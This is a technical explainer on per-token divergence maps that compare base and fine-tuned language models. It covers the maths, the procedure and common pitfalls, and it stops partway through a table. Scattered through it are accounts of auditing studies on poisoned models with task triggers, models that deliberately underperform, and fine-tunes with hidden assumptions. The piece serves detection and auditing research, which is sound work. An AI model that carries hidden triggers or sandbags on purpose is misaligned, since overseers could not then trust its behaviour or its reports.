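# Per-token divergence maps between base and fine-tuned language models

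## What is compared, and where the method comes from

A per-token divergence map compares two language models, usually a base model and a version of it that has been trained further, on the same text. The map gives each word or word-piece a score for how differently the two models predicted it. Researchers make these maps to find out what the further training changed.

In an invented example, a chat model answers a question with "Thank you for asking! The capital of France is Paris." and its base model then processes the same question and reply. As is common, the two models rank the same next word first at nearly every position, such as "you" after "Thank", "France" after "capital of", and "Paris" at the end. They disagree sharply only at the start, where the chat model gives "Thank" a high probability and the base model gives it very little. Drawn in colour, the map shows one dark word followed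 by a pale line. The score on the dark word compares the predictions the two models made from the question alone, before "Thank" appeared.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) includes maps of real answers that colour each token by how far the base model departs from the chat model. One example answers the question of who created Superman and includes the words "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the chat model gives a probability of 48% to "artists" and 45% to "writers", while the base model gives 13% to "artists" and 58% to "writers". This disagreement is milder than the one over "Thank" because the two models have much the same leading candidates, in a different order.

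### Tokens, probabilities and kinds of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. In the Superman answer, "Superman" is two tokens, "Super" and "man", the surname Siegel is "Sie" and "gel", and the year 1938 is four separate digits. A map shows a score for each token, so half a word can be dark while the other half is pale.

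At each position the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, define this number, the logit, as the score before the softmax. The softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results,

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 71%, 26% and 4%. The full list of probabilities is the next-token distribution, and it is the thing that a divergence map compares.

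To generate text, software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can sample, which means picking a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token. Most papers call the second method greedy decoding, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes it as greedy sampling.

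Some distributions put nearly everything on one token and others spread it over many. Entropy measures the spread:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06. Fine-tuning can change entropy a great deal. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma4-31B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the first token of the answer, the base model spreads its probability fairly widely, while the tuned model puts almost all of it on one token. When the experiment forced each model to begin with less probable tokens, the base model's share of correct answers fell from 70% with its first-ranked token to 55% with its twentieth, but the tuned model's share stayed nearly the same. The tuned model's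 strong preference for one opening therefore gave it almost no gain in accuracy. The comparison does not show which stage of training produced the preference.

A base model has been pre-trained to predict the next token across a large body of text but has not yet been trained on instructions. Lin and colleagues note that, given a question, it may repeat the question, make up further ones or add loosely related context. Fine-tuning continues the training on something narrower. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate texts that the developers supply. The most familiar case is instruction tuning, which Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) describe in *Localize-and-Detect* as fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses from selected tasks, such as summarization and question answering. Developers of chat models often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which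 a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, an automatic check scores them (for a mathematics problem, it might test whether the final number is right), and training makes the successful ones more probable. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, contrasts this with SFT, which optimises a model to imitate target tokens. There is some reason to expect the two methods to produce different patterns on a divergence map, because RLVR trains a model only on answers it could already produce, whereas SFT text may come from a person or a different model.

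### Why both models must receive the same text

Reading two models' answers to the same question side by side gives an overall impression, but it doesn't work for a position-by-position comparison. If the chat model opens with "Thank" and the base model opens with "Superman", the tenth tokens of the two answers sit in different sentences. The next-token distributions there will differ mostly because the preceding nine tokens differ, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from training.

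Very small numerical differences can make two free-running outputs diverge, even when the same weights produce both. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports experiments across various hardware, software and precision settings. In one example, a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ran under greedy decoding with different batch sizes and different numbers and types of GPUs. Rounding differences in early tokens grew into different chains of thought. Accuracy varied by up to 9%, and response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

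The remedy is to fix the text in advance. In the procedure of Lin and colleagues, the chat model first writes a complete answer. Then, for each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and all the answer tokens before that position, and the researchers record its distribution for the next token. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) calls this step "replay". The base model receives "Thank" as the first token even if it would have produced a different one, and it predicts the second token from there. Later positions therefore remain comparable after the models disagree.

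Sun and colleagues state that since both models process the same context, any difference between their distributions comes from fine-tuning. This holds only to the extent that the contexts are identical. Lin and colleagues put the question in a different template for each model, so the answer was the same for both models but the text before it was not. The two models also need the same vocabulary, since otherwise a position in one token sequence has no exact counterpart in the other.

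Because both models are given the same text, the map shows how the base model behaves on text that another model generated. A pale "Paris" means that the base model also predicts "Paris" after "Thank you for asking! The capital of France is". Left to itself, the base model might have listed further questions about France and never reached the word. Finding out what it would have written requires letting it generate.

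### What a map answers

A map shows where in a text the predictions changed and by how much, but not why. Sun and colleagues look for models that an attacker has poisoned by training them on planted examples, so that they insert biased content whenever they get a certain kind of task. A poisoned task raises the divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, but so does a harmless task that the model was fine-tuned on. Sun and colleagues therefore use divergence only to shortlist tasks. They then sample answers from both models and search for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the base model's.

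*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning models for safety, averages the divergence between the trained and base models at each position. The average stays high throughout the answers to safety prompts and very low on general ones. These results support the conclusion that the training altered predictions well beyond the opening words and mostly left other topics alone. The paper goes further and takes the high divergence on safety prompts to demonstrate "a deep and persistent change in the model's reasoning process", but a model that had only learned a new and wordier style of refusing would also score high from start to finish.

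Between input and logits, a language model computes activations, long vectors of numbers at each layer and position, and two models can make similar predictions through different internal computations. The phrase "model diffing" covers comparisons of both predictions and internals, which causes some confusion. It is an analogy with software review, where engineers read only what changed since the last version. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, the phrase comes from a post about the views of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, and the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic made it popular. According to the same entry, the phrase may refer specifically to internal, mechanistic changes. A divergence map is model diffing only in the wide sense, because it compares predictions.

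A map can also be accurate but show only trivial differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) searched for the tokens on which two models disagree most. The search found them, but the disagreements were mainly low-level formatting patterns. Their main experiments compared finished answers, and included a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither of their two methods found this assumption on 1,000 real user prompts, and a later check showed that it never appeared in the wording of an answer in that data.

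A map contains somewhat more information than finished answers do, because it also reflects the probabilities of tokens that were not sampled. Kocher and colleagues use this information and report that small shifts in logits can reveal a model's fine-tuning topic even on unrelated web text. Still, the choice of text limits what any map can reveal. A map that shows little divergence on a hundred cooking questions is weak evidence that the models also behave similarly on medical ones.

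### From LMdiff to model auditing

Token-by-token comparison of language models predates chat models. Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues (2021) presented an interactive tool for it in *LMDIFF*, when existing tools offered little support for such comparisons. LMdiff is now dated, as its public version came with nine models, all GPT-2, BERT or their descendants, none of them chat models. Several of its design decisions are still relevant because anyone who builds a map today has to make the same choices.

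For each token of a chosen text, LMdiff displayed the probability each model gave it and its rank among that model's candidates. It included ranks because a scaling factor in the softmax can sharpen or flatten the probabilities without changing their order. It coloured tokens white where the models agreed, and red or blue depending on which model favoured the token more. Clicking on a token showed both models' top predictions at that position. The tool could also cap ranks at 50 before subtracting them, on the reasoning that a move from rank 1 to rank 5 matters more than a move from 44 to 60.

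Most text shows nothing of interest, so the second half of the tool searched a corpus for snippets that did. LMdiff ran both models over the whole corpus beforehand and scored every snippet by the average, median, upper quartile or few largest of its differences. It then showed the user the 50 highest-scoring snippets for each measure. This search turned up a commonsense question whose correct answer GPT-2 ranked third and DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to copy GPT-2's output, ranked 466th. The search also turned up odd data. On a corpus of biomedical text, the top results included repetitive, nonsensical character strings that one model happened to predict much better than the other.

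LMdiff's case study of fine-tuning compared GPT-2 with a version further trained on research papers about language processing. On an abstract from that field, the fine-tuned model mostly gave higher probability to technical terms such as "attention", as one would expect, but the original gave higher probability to the names of languages and the word "Transformer". Strobelt and colleagues offered no explanation and suggested a closer study. They said that the tool yields hypotheses, which then need statistical tests. They left out KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two whole distributions, because they found its values too hard to interpret, but most later work has used it.

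Researchers began applying the method to chat models in 2023. Lin and colleagues grouped the token positions in chat answers by how highly the base model ranked the chat model's token, and argued from the result that chat tuning mostly changes style. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and chat versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo, found that the two disagree more often where the base model is uncertain, and inserted the chat model's tokens at those positions to steer the base model. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reused the rank categories to compare SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Sparse but Critical* applied the comparison of whole distributions to several RLVR-trained models, and swapped tokens between the base and trained models to test whether the divergent positions matter.

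The latest users are auditors, who want to know whether a released model has hidden behaviors. Auditing is slow. In one exercise that Kocher and colleagues describe, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases of a reward model, and some failed after tens of researcher-hours. In another, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified one correctly. Comparing logits appeals to auditors because it works on ordinary text and needs no access to a model's internals. Sun and colleagues tested the approach on 216 poisoned models and found that the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position were enough to rank the suspect tasks. Using differences in the models' internal states did no better.

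## Choosing the text and running both models

A divergence map covers only the text it is computed on, so choosing the text comes before choosing the measure. Researchers draw on four sources: answers written by the fine-tuned model, answers written by the base model, general web text, and text from a domain where they suspect the model has changed.

| Shared text | Question it suits | What it tends to miss |
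|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's responses | Where would the base model have departed from these answers? | Habits that the fine-tuning removed |
| Base model's responses | What has the fine-tuned model become less likely to write? | New habits that the base model never shows |
| General web text | Has anything shifted, and roughly on what topics? | Behavior that depends on the chat format or on an unusual request |
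| Text from a suspected domain | Is this particular suspicion right? | Everything outside the domain |

### What each kind of text reveals

Several of the studies described earlier, including the work of Lin and colleagues on chat models, run both models on the fine-tuned model's own responses. The main advantage is that the text then includes any new behavior the model displays. If fine-tuning taught a model to recommend a certain brand, the brand's name appears in some of its answers, and the map shows how little probability the base model gave to that name. The base model's answers might never mention the brand.

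*Sparse but Critical* adds another reason. It treats the trained model's response as a reference path, so the scores measure how far the base model would have to change to follow it. This suits a researcher who plans to swap tokens between the models later, because the trained model chose each token in the text. The chain rule provides a mathematical reason as well, which the next section explains.

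The drawback is that the text is biased toward the model that wrote it. Suppose that at some position the fine-tuned model gives 60% to "the" and 40% to "a", while the base model gives the reverse. Sampling from the fine-tuned model picks "the" more often, and whenever it does, the fine-tuned model has given the higher probability to the word in the text. Over many positions its average log-probability will exceed the base model's, whatever the training did. So if a fine-tuned model predicts its own answers better than the base model does, that shows only that the two models differ.

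The same bias affects comparisons between kinds of training. *Sparse but Critical* reports that an SFT model's divergent positions are mostly where the base model is unsure, and adds that the SFT model's text may itself make the base model more uncertain. The paper also scores two models, trained with different reinforcement learning methods, each on its own responses, so the text changes along with the training method. Anyone ranking two fine-tuned models by how much they changed should also score both on the same text.

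Base-model responses instead show how the fine-tuned model reacts to text it might not write itself. Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse questions about lock-picking. On its own answer, a short refusal, the map will be dark at the first word or two. On the base model's answer, which explains how to pick a lock, the map shows whether the fine-tuned model would still try to refuse in the third sentence or would carry on with the explanation. Base models often wander from the question, though, so much of the text may have little to do with it.

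*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses completions from both a base model and a trained version of it. It scores each completion with KL divergence, taking the model that wrote it as the reference, and averages the scores separately over tokens in factual claims that the evidence supports and tokens in claims that it does not. The design is sensible, but it changes the text and the direction of the KL together, so a gap between the two sets of scores could come from either. Computing both directions on both sets of completions would separate the two causes without running the models again.

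General web text can be reused for any number of fine-tuned models with the same tokenizer, because neither the base nor the fine-tuned model wrote it. Kocher and colleagues found that FineWeb, a large collection of web pages assembled for pre-training, was enough to reveal what most of their models had learned in fine-tuning. By default, they suggest using only the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 documents.

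Even so, the choice of corpus affected the results. One test model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, reproduced the 52 biases from the auditing exercise described earlier, in the form of false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models favor Spanish answers that contain a color word, and tokens for colors appeared when the reference text was Spanish or multilingual. Another concerned writing probabilities as odds, and it appeared when the reference text was the GSM8K mathematics problems. An auditor who didn't know about these beliefs would have had no particular reason to try either corpus, so it makes sense to run several varied ones that take little compute.

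The choice of text matters less when the change is spread evenly through the model. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which store their weights with fewer bits, had moved from the original. The correlation between this distance and benchmark scores was −0.72 when the distance was measured on Wikipedia text and −0.73 on responses to a mixture of instructions. Quantization slightly changes the model's behavior on nearly all topics, so most text will show the change. Fine-tuning can leave most topics unaffected, and then the text has to cover the topic that changed.

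Text from a suspected domain gives the best chance of detecting a change there, if there is one. It needs a comparison set, because a high average divergence on medical questions is hard to interpret without the average from the same two models on, for example, the same number of cooking questions in the same format and of similar length.

A researcher who uses text from more than one source should keep a separate map for each, because responses can differ greatly in length and pooling them lets the longer ones dominate. Kempf and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on risky financial advice and found that its average response shrank from 496 tokens to 68. With one response from each model pooled for every prompt, 88% of the positions would come from the base model's text.

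### How prompt coverage limits the result

Even the fine-tuned model's responses contain a behavior only if the prompts elicit it. Kempf and colleagues examined this after failing, as described earlier, to detect a Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. They first ruled out a faulty fine-tune by confirming that the model showed the trait as intended on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?"

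They then had another language model rate each of their 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to bring out such an assumption. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and for most of them the user's gender would make no difference to the answer. Only 57 prompts scored 4 or higher.

Coverage was only part of the problem. The researchers sampled 200 responses to each of the 57 prompts from both models and asked a judge model whether each response assumed a female user. The rate was below 7% for both the base and the fine-tuned model, with no significant difference. They repeated the test with 513 top-rated prompts picked from 19,855, and the two models were again nearly identical. One suitable prompt asked for safety tips for a travel guide to Morocco, and the fine-tuned model wrote "As a woman" or something similar in 30% of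 its responses. The judge was also unreliable. It classed one response containing "especially for women" as assuming a female user and another containing the same phrase as neutral.

The two methods that missed the trait compared finished answers, not next-token probabilities, so they did not test divergence maps. In one, a language model listed the differences between paired answers and software grouped them into themes. In the other, a separate model read the answers, and the researchers checked which of its internal features were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. The researchers' KL search, described earlier, compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, not the gender model and its base.

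On the gender model, a map might have shown a small rise in the probability of "dress" even where the model went on to write "suit", but only at positions where a word for clothing, or another gender-related word, was a plausible next word. Kempf and colleagues suggest writing prompts aimed at the suspected trait, which is also good advice for maps.

If the trait adds 0.1 to the average score of the 57 suitable answers and nothing to the rest, and the answers are equally long, the average over all 1,000 rises by only 0.0057. Narrow changes therefore barely affect corpus averages, so it is better to sort the positions by score and read the highest ones. A random sample can also miss rare triggers. If one prompt in a thousand brings out a behavior, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. With 3,000 prompts, the chance falls to 5%.

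### The procedure

The steps below assume that both models have open weights and fit in memory together.

1. Collect the prompts. If the shared text includes responses, generate them with one model and save the token ids it produced, along with the sampling settings.
2. Build each sequence once. Apply the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) to the prompt, append the response's token ids, and label every token as template, prompt or response.
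3. Load both models in the same precision and run each one over the saved ids.
4. Convert the logits to 32-bit numbers, cut them to the vocabulary that the two models share, and turn them into log-probabilities.
5. Compute one score per position and attach it to the token that comes next.
6. Save the score, the token and its label, the log-probability that each model gave to the token, and each model's ten most probable tokens.
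7. Discard the full distributions and move on to the next batch.

In pseudocode, with KL divergence as the example and the fine-tuned model as its reference, steps 3 to 5 are:

```
a = log_softmax(float32(tuned(ids)[:, :V]))
b = log_softmax(float32(base(ids)[:, :V]))
for t in 1 .. n-1:
    score[t+1] = sum(exp(a[t]) * (a[t] - b[t]))
```

Here `n` is the sequence length and `V` is the size of the shared vocabulary. At this stage, each model processes the whole sequence in a single pass and makes a prediction at every position without generating any text, so scoring is much faster than writing the responses.

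Step 1 uses token ids because the same text can be tokenized in more than one way. A model might generate "Superman" as "Sup" and "erman", while the tokenizer would split the finished word into "Super" and "man". Converting the response to text and back would then put tokens on the map that the model never produced.

The 32-bit conversion in step 4 matters because models usually run in 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, the most common of these, numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced an eighth apart, and many top logits fall in that range. Raising a logit by an eighth raises its token's probability relative to any other token's by about 13%. Converting the logits to 32 bits can't restore lost precision, but it prevents further loss in the softmax, which adds up some 150,000 terms. A careful implementation also does the last matrix multiplication, which produces the logits, in 32 bits.

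Step 7 is there to save storage. Full distributions for one million positions, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 2 bytes per number, take 300 GB for each model. Saving only ten tokens from each model, with 4 bytes for the id and 4 for the log-probability, takes 160 bytes per position, or 0.16 GB for the million. Nikolić and colleagues give similar figures for Qwen3.6, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. A full distribution takes about 485 KB per position and a list of the top 60 tokens takes 480 bytes, so a million positions need roughly 500 GB for full distributions or less than half a gigabyte for the lists. For the 30,000 positions that Kocher and colleagues recommend, a researcher could keep the full distributions, which take about 9 GB per model with a 150,000-token vocabulary.

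Working memory can also run out. The 32-bit logits for one 2,000-token sequence take up 1.2 GB, so a batch of sixteen needs 19 GB for each model. Scoring a few hundred positions at a time avoids this.

If only one model fits in memory, the comparison takes two passes. Nikolić and colleagues run the reference model first and save its top 60 tokens at each position, then run the other model on the same sequences and score it against the saved record. The score is approximate because the saved distributions are cut short, and the next section covers the effect of this. An exact method is to save the last activation vector before the logits and later multiply it by the model's output matrix to recover the full distribution. This takes about 8 GB per million positions for a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries. Some models apply a further function to the logits, which the script must also apply.

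API users have fewer options. Kempf and colleagues fed each Gemini response to both releases and computed an approximate KL divergence from the 20 most probable tokens.

### Errors that still produce a plausible map

Most mistakes in this procedure raise no error message. The map looks normal, but some words are shaded incorrectly.

The most common mistake is a shift by one position. A model's output at position *t* is its prediction for token *t*+1, so a script that pairs scores and tokens with the same index puts every score one token too early. In the earlier example, "Thank you for asking! The capital of France is Paris.", the dark mark would fall on the last template token before the answer, and "Thank" would be pale. This error doesn't show up in the histogram of scores, since only the labels are wrong. The log-probabilities from step 6 are a better check. The fine-tuned model should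 give a high probability to most tokens of its own response, so if nearly all of those probabilities are close to zero, the labels are misaligned.

The same confusion can leave the first response token unscored. If the prompt fills positions 1 to *m* and the response fills positions *m*+1 to *n*, Nikolić and colleagues score positions *m* to *n*−1, because the model predicts the first response token at the last prompt token. A script that starts at *m*+1 misses that prediction, and with chat models, the base and fine-tuned versions often differ most on the first word. The number of scores should equal the number of response tokens.

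When each model has its own loading code, one may add a beginning-of-text marker that the other leaves out, or add it twice. This shifts one sequence relative to the other, so the models predict different tokens at every index and the scores are high almost everywhere. Feeding both models the same saved token ids prevents this.

Different tokenizers also cause many high scores, since token 5,000 may be "cat" in one vocabulary and "ing" in the other. Encoding a few hundred varied texts with both tokenizers and checking that the ids match takes a minute. Kocher and colleagues' method requires a shared tokenizer, though they mention that aligning tokens across two tokenizers might remove this requirement.

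Developers often round a model's output size up to a convenient number, so a tokenizer with 150,000 entries may belong to a model with 150,016 outputs. The extra 16 correspond to no token, so their logits are meaningless. Fine-tuned models may also have new tokens that the base model lacks. Most scripts stop with an error if the two output sizes differ, but if the sizes match, the meaningless outputs enter the softmax in both models unnoticed. Cutting both sets of logits to the shared vocabulary before the softmax solves this, and recording how much probability the cut removed shows whether the cut mattered.

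There is no perfect way to handle chat templates, because their markers may never have occurred in the base model's pre-training text. The base model's predictions just after the markers can then be close to arbitrary. This produces a band of high scores on the markers and the first few response tokens, and this band looks much the same whatever the question.

Using the chat template for both models keeps the contexts identical, but the format is unfamiliar to the base model. Separate templates, which Lin and colleagues used, give the base model a more natural prompt but make the contexts differ. A plain layout with the words "Question" and "Answer" is familiar to base models, though the chat model may behave less like a chat model in it. Deleting the first few response tokens from the results would remove the template artifact along with any real change in how answers begin. It is better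 to run the text under two of these layouts and trust the positions that score high in both. Some templates also insert a default instruction or today's date, which is another reason to build the sequence once and save it.

Prompt tokens should stay in the context but be left out of the average. Suppose a 400-token prompt has a mean score of 0.02 and a 100-token response has a mean of 0.30. The pooled mean is 0.076, and it would fall further if the user had written a longer question. Nikolić and colleagues restrict scoring to the response for this reason. Prompt tokens can also raise the average. Developers commonly train chat models only on the model's turns, so the fine-tuned model's predictions of the user's words may drift unintentionally and make the prompt the darkest part of the map. Separate averages for each label reveal both problems.

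Sequences in a batch must have equal length, so software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If the script scores these tokens, or the model's position count includes them, short texts will score higher than long ones. A short text should get nearly the same scores alone as in a batch with a long one.

### Noise and the two controls

The results in that last check will rarely be identical. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the batch size affects the order in which a GPU adds them. Rounding errors grew in the experiments on numerical nondeterminism described earlier because the models were generating freely. With a fixed text, an early rounding error can't change the later tokens, so the noise in a map should be much smaller. The amount of noise depends on the hardware, the software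 and the model, so only a measurement on the same setup is reliable.

The researcher measures this noise by scoring the base model against itself, changing only the batch size, the order of the texts, or the numerical precision between the two runs. Every score above zero is then noise. If 99.9% of these scores are below some value, that value is a reasonable minimum threshold for calling a position divergent. In a map of a million positions, about 1,000 would still exceed it by chance.

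Each measure needs its own threshold. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a tiny rounding error can swap them. A measure of top-token agreement would then count a disagreement, while the KL divergence would be about 0.000008.

Quantized copies indicate how large the effect of reduced precision can be. The blog post *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) compares several compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with an 8-bit version over 65,536 tokens each. The closest copy, which uses about 7 bits per weight, had a median KL of 0.004 and a mean of 0.010, but 1% of positions exceeded 0.11 and the highest reached 3.09. Because the 8-bit reference is also compressed, these figures understate the distance from the original, according to the post. A single position with a KL of 3 is therefore weak evidence of an effect of fine-tuning, unless the same position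 has a low KL in the self-comparison.

Nikolić and colleagues found 18 compressed copies of Qwen3.6 that kept at least 99% of the original's combined benchmark score, with a mean KL from the original as high as 0.094. For the coding model Devstral-Small-2-24B, 22 copies met the same standard, with a mean KL as high as 0.060. So a fine-tuned model with a mean KL of 0.05 from its base may differ from it no more than a usable compressed copy does.

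However, among the near-original compressed copies of Qwen3.6, those with a higher KL also changed more individual answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right (a correlation of 0.94). The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Loading the base model in 4 bits and the fine-tuned model in 16, perhaps to save memory, would mix these kinds of compression effects into the map.

The self-comparison removes numerical noise but not the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. To account for those, the researcher needs a harmless fine-tune of the same base model, trained by the same method for about as long, on ordinary data without the suspected behavior. The researcher then runs both fine-tuned models on the same text and first examines the positions that are dark only in the suspect model's map.

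The Gemma experiment shows why this is useful. Kempf and colleagues found that the gender model gave shorter, less detailed answers, which occasionally repeated text or broke off. These differences were real, but they were by-products of the model's training. A harmless fine-tune on data of a similar style would probably have shown some of the same changes, and the researchers could have set those aside. The control should match the suspect model in training method as well as length, because *Sparse but Critical* found that SFT disturbs many more positions than RLVR.

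Training a control costs money, and an outside auditor may not know what data or method the developers used. A public fine-tune of the same base model is a cheaper substitute. The auditor can still set aside positions that are dark for both models. But the public model will differ from the suspect model in more ways than a trained control would, so a position that is dark only for the suspect model could reflect one of those other differences.

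### The diffing toolkit's KL method

Researchers who prefer existing code can start with science-of-finetuning's *Diffing Toolkit*, an open-source framework for comparing base models with fine-tuned versions. Kocher and colleagues, who ran their experiments in it, credit its construction to Julian Minder and Clément Dumas. KL divergence is one of its methods, and the user selects it with a setting on the command line:

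```
python main.py diffing/method=kl
```

Two further settings select the base model and the "organism", the toolkit's term for a fine-tuned variant. The README's example, `organism=caps model=gemma3_1B`, uses a small Gemma model. According to the README of aisilab's *Diffing Toolkit*, a fork of the same repository, the KL method computes the per-token KL divergence between the output distributions of the base and fine-tuned models and identifies where they diverge most. An interactive dashboard then displays the results.

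The toolkit also has a preprocessing stage that extracts and saves activations from both models. According to the fork's README, only methods that train on large collections of activations need it. The KL method trains nothing, so a user who wants only a divergence map can skip preprocessing with `pipeline.mode=diffing`.

The fork includes a test of whether a method's output is useful. A language model agent receives the output, can question both models, and must work out what the fine-tuning was for. A second language model grades its answer against the truth. The baseline agent can question both models but has no other information.

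Neither README specifies which model comes first in the KL formula or how the method treats template and prompt tokens. These choices affect the scores, so a user should check them in the method's code before comparing its output with published figures.

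## Choosing the measure of difference

The procedure so far produces two next-token distributions at each position, and a measure turns the pair into one number. Depending on the measure, the same position can appear changed or unchanged. Two invented positions, each with a vocabulary of four tokens, illustrate this. At position A, a model fine-tuned to talk like a pirate some of the time is about to greet a user. At position B, the model is choosing an adjective, and the fine-tuning has changed almost nothing.

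| Position | Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Hello" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A | "Hi" | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A | "Hey" | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| A | "Ahoy" | 0.001 | 0.401 |
| B | "big" | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| B | "large" | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| B | "huge" | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | "vast" | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the formulas below, $f(v)$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to token $v$, and $b(v)$ is the probability that the base model gives it. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

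### Measures that compare whole distributions

KL divergence averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the distribution that comes first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, b) = \sum_v f(v)\log\frac{f(v)}{b(v)}.$$

At position A, "Hello" contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or −0.29. "Ahoy" contributes 0.401 × log(0.401/0.001), or 2.40, and the other two tokens contribute nothing, so the total is 2.11. With the base model first, "Hello" contributes 0.53 and "Ahoy" −0.006, for a total of 0.52.

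The two directions differ because KL weights each token by its probability under the first model. With the fine-tuned model first, KL is large where that model often produces a token that was very improbable under the base model. With the base model first, it is large where fine-tuning has made a common token very rare. Putting the base model first is therefore the better choice for an auditor who suspects that fine-tuning removed a behavior, such as warnings about drug interactions. At position B, both directions give 0.0002.

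JS divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m = \tfrac12(f+b)$, and takes the mean of the two results:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(f, b) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,m).$$

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.693, which it reaches when the two models have no candidate token in common. Position A scores 0.165 and position B 0.00005. JS depends little on how improbable a token was before fine-tuning. If the base model had given "Ahoy" a probability of one in a billion, and the probability taken from "Ahoy" had gone to "Hello", KL with the fine-tuned model first would rise from 2.11 to 7.65, while JS would rise only from 0.165 to 0.168.

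Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(f, b) = \tfrac12\sum_v |f(v)-b(v)|.$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that moved between the two models' next-token distributions. It is 0.40 at position A and 0.01 at position B, and it always lies between 0 and 1. It is the easiest of these measures to explain to a newcomer, but a token that goes from almost impossible to 1% adds no more to the total than one that goes from 50% to 51%.

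Kempf and colleagues scored positions with a ratio, in which $H$ is the entropy defined earlier:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{H(f) + H(b)}.$$

The division is meant to give higher scores to positions where the models disagree than to positions where both are merely unsure. With the fine-tuned model as the first argument of the KL divergence, position A scores 1.58 and position B scores 0.0001.

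### Measures that look at single tokens

The log-ratio of the token that occurs is $\log f(x) - \log b(x)$, where $x$ is the token in the shared text. It requires the least computation of the measures because it uses only one number from each model. A single score is noisy because it depends on which token the text contains. At position A, the log-ratio is −0.59 if the text continues with "Hello" and 5.99 if it continues with "Ahoy", although the two distributions are the same in both cases. A sum over many tokens is informative. The average log-ratio is $\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, b)$ over tokens sampled from the fine-tuned model and $-\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, f)$ over tokens sampled from the base model.

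Top-1 disagreement is 1 if the two models have different most probable tokens and 0 otherwise. Position B scores 1 and position A scores 0, whereas every measure in the previous group scores A higher than B.

Rank shift, from Lin and colleagues, is a finer version. The fine-tuned model picks a token by greedy decoding, and the researcher looks up that token's rank in the base model. Rank 1 is unshifted, ranks 2 and 3 are marginal, and rank 4 or beyond is shifted. Position A is unshifted because "Hello" is still the fine-tuned model's first choice, and position B is marginal. But with ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned model would open with "Ahoy" two times in five, and "Ahoy" has base rank 4, which counts as shifted. So rank shift on greedy text is a good guide to a model that will run greedily, but it can miss a great deal about one that will sample.

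Lin and colleagues describe marginal tokens as ones the base model is still likely to sample and shifted tokens as ones it is rather unlikely to sample, but rank alone does not determine how likely a token is. If the base model gives its first choice 99.9%, the second can have at most 0.1%. If it gives ten tokens about 10% each, the ninth is almost as likely as the first. Lin and colleagues also report the base model's probability for the fine-tuned model's top token, which avoids this problem. This probability is 0.90 at position A and 0.47 at position B. Single tokens also affect its mean less than they affect the mean rank, which one token with a base rank of 10,000 would raise by about 10 over 1,000 positions.

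The logit difference, used by Kocher and colleagues, is a score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\Delta(v) = z^{\text{tuned}}_v - z^{\text{base}}_v.$$

The logit difference does not depend on how probable a token is. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million, its logit rises by 4.6 relative to other tokens, but it contributes less than 0.000001 to the KL. This helps explain why logit differences can reveal a fine-tuning topic even on unrelated text.

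| Measure | Position A | Position B | Reacts most to |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, fine-tuned model first | 2.11 | 0.0002 | Tokens that used to be improbable |
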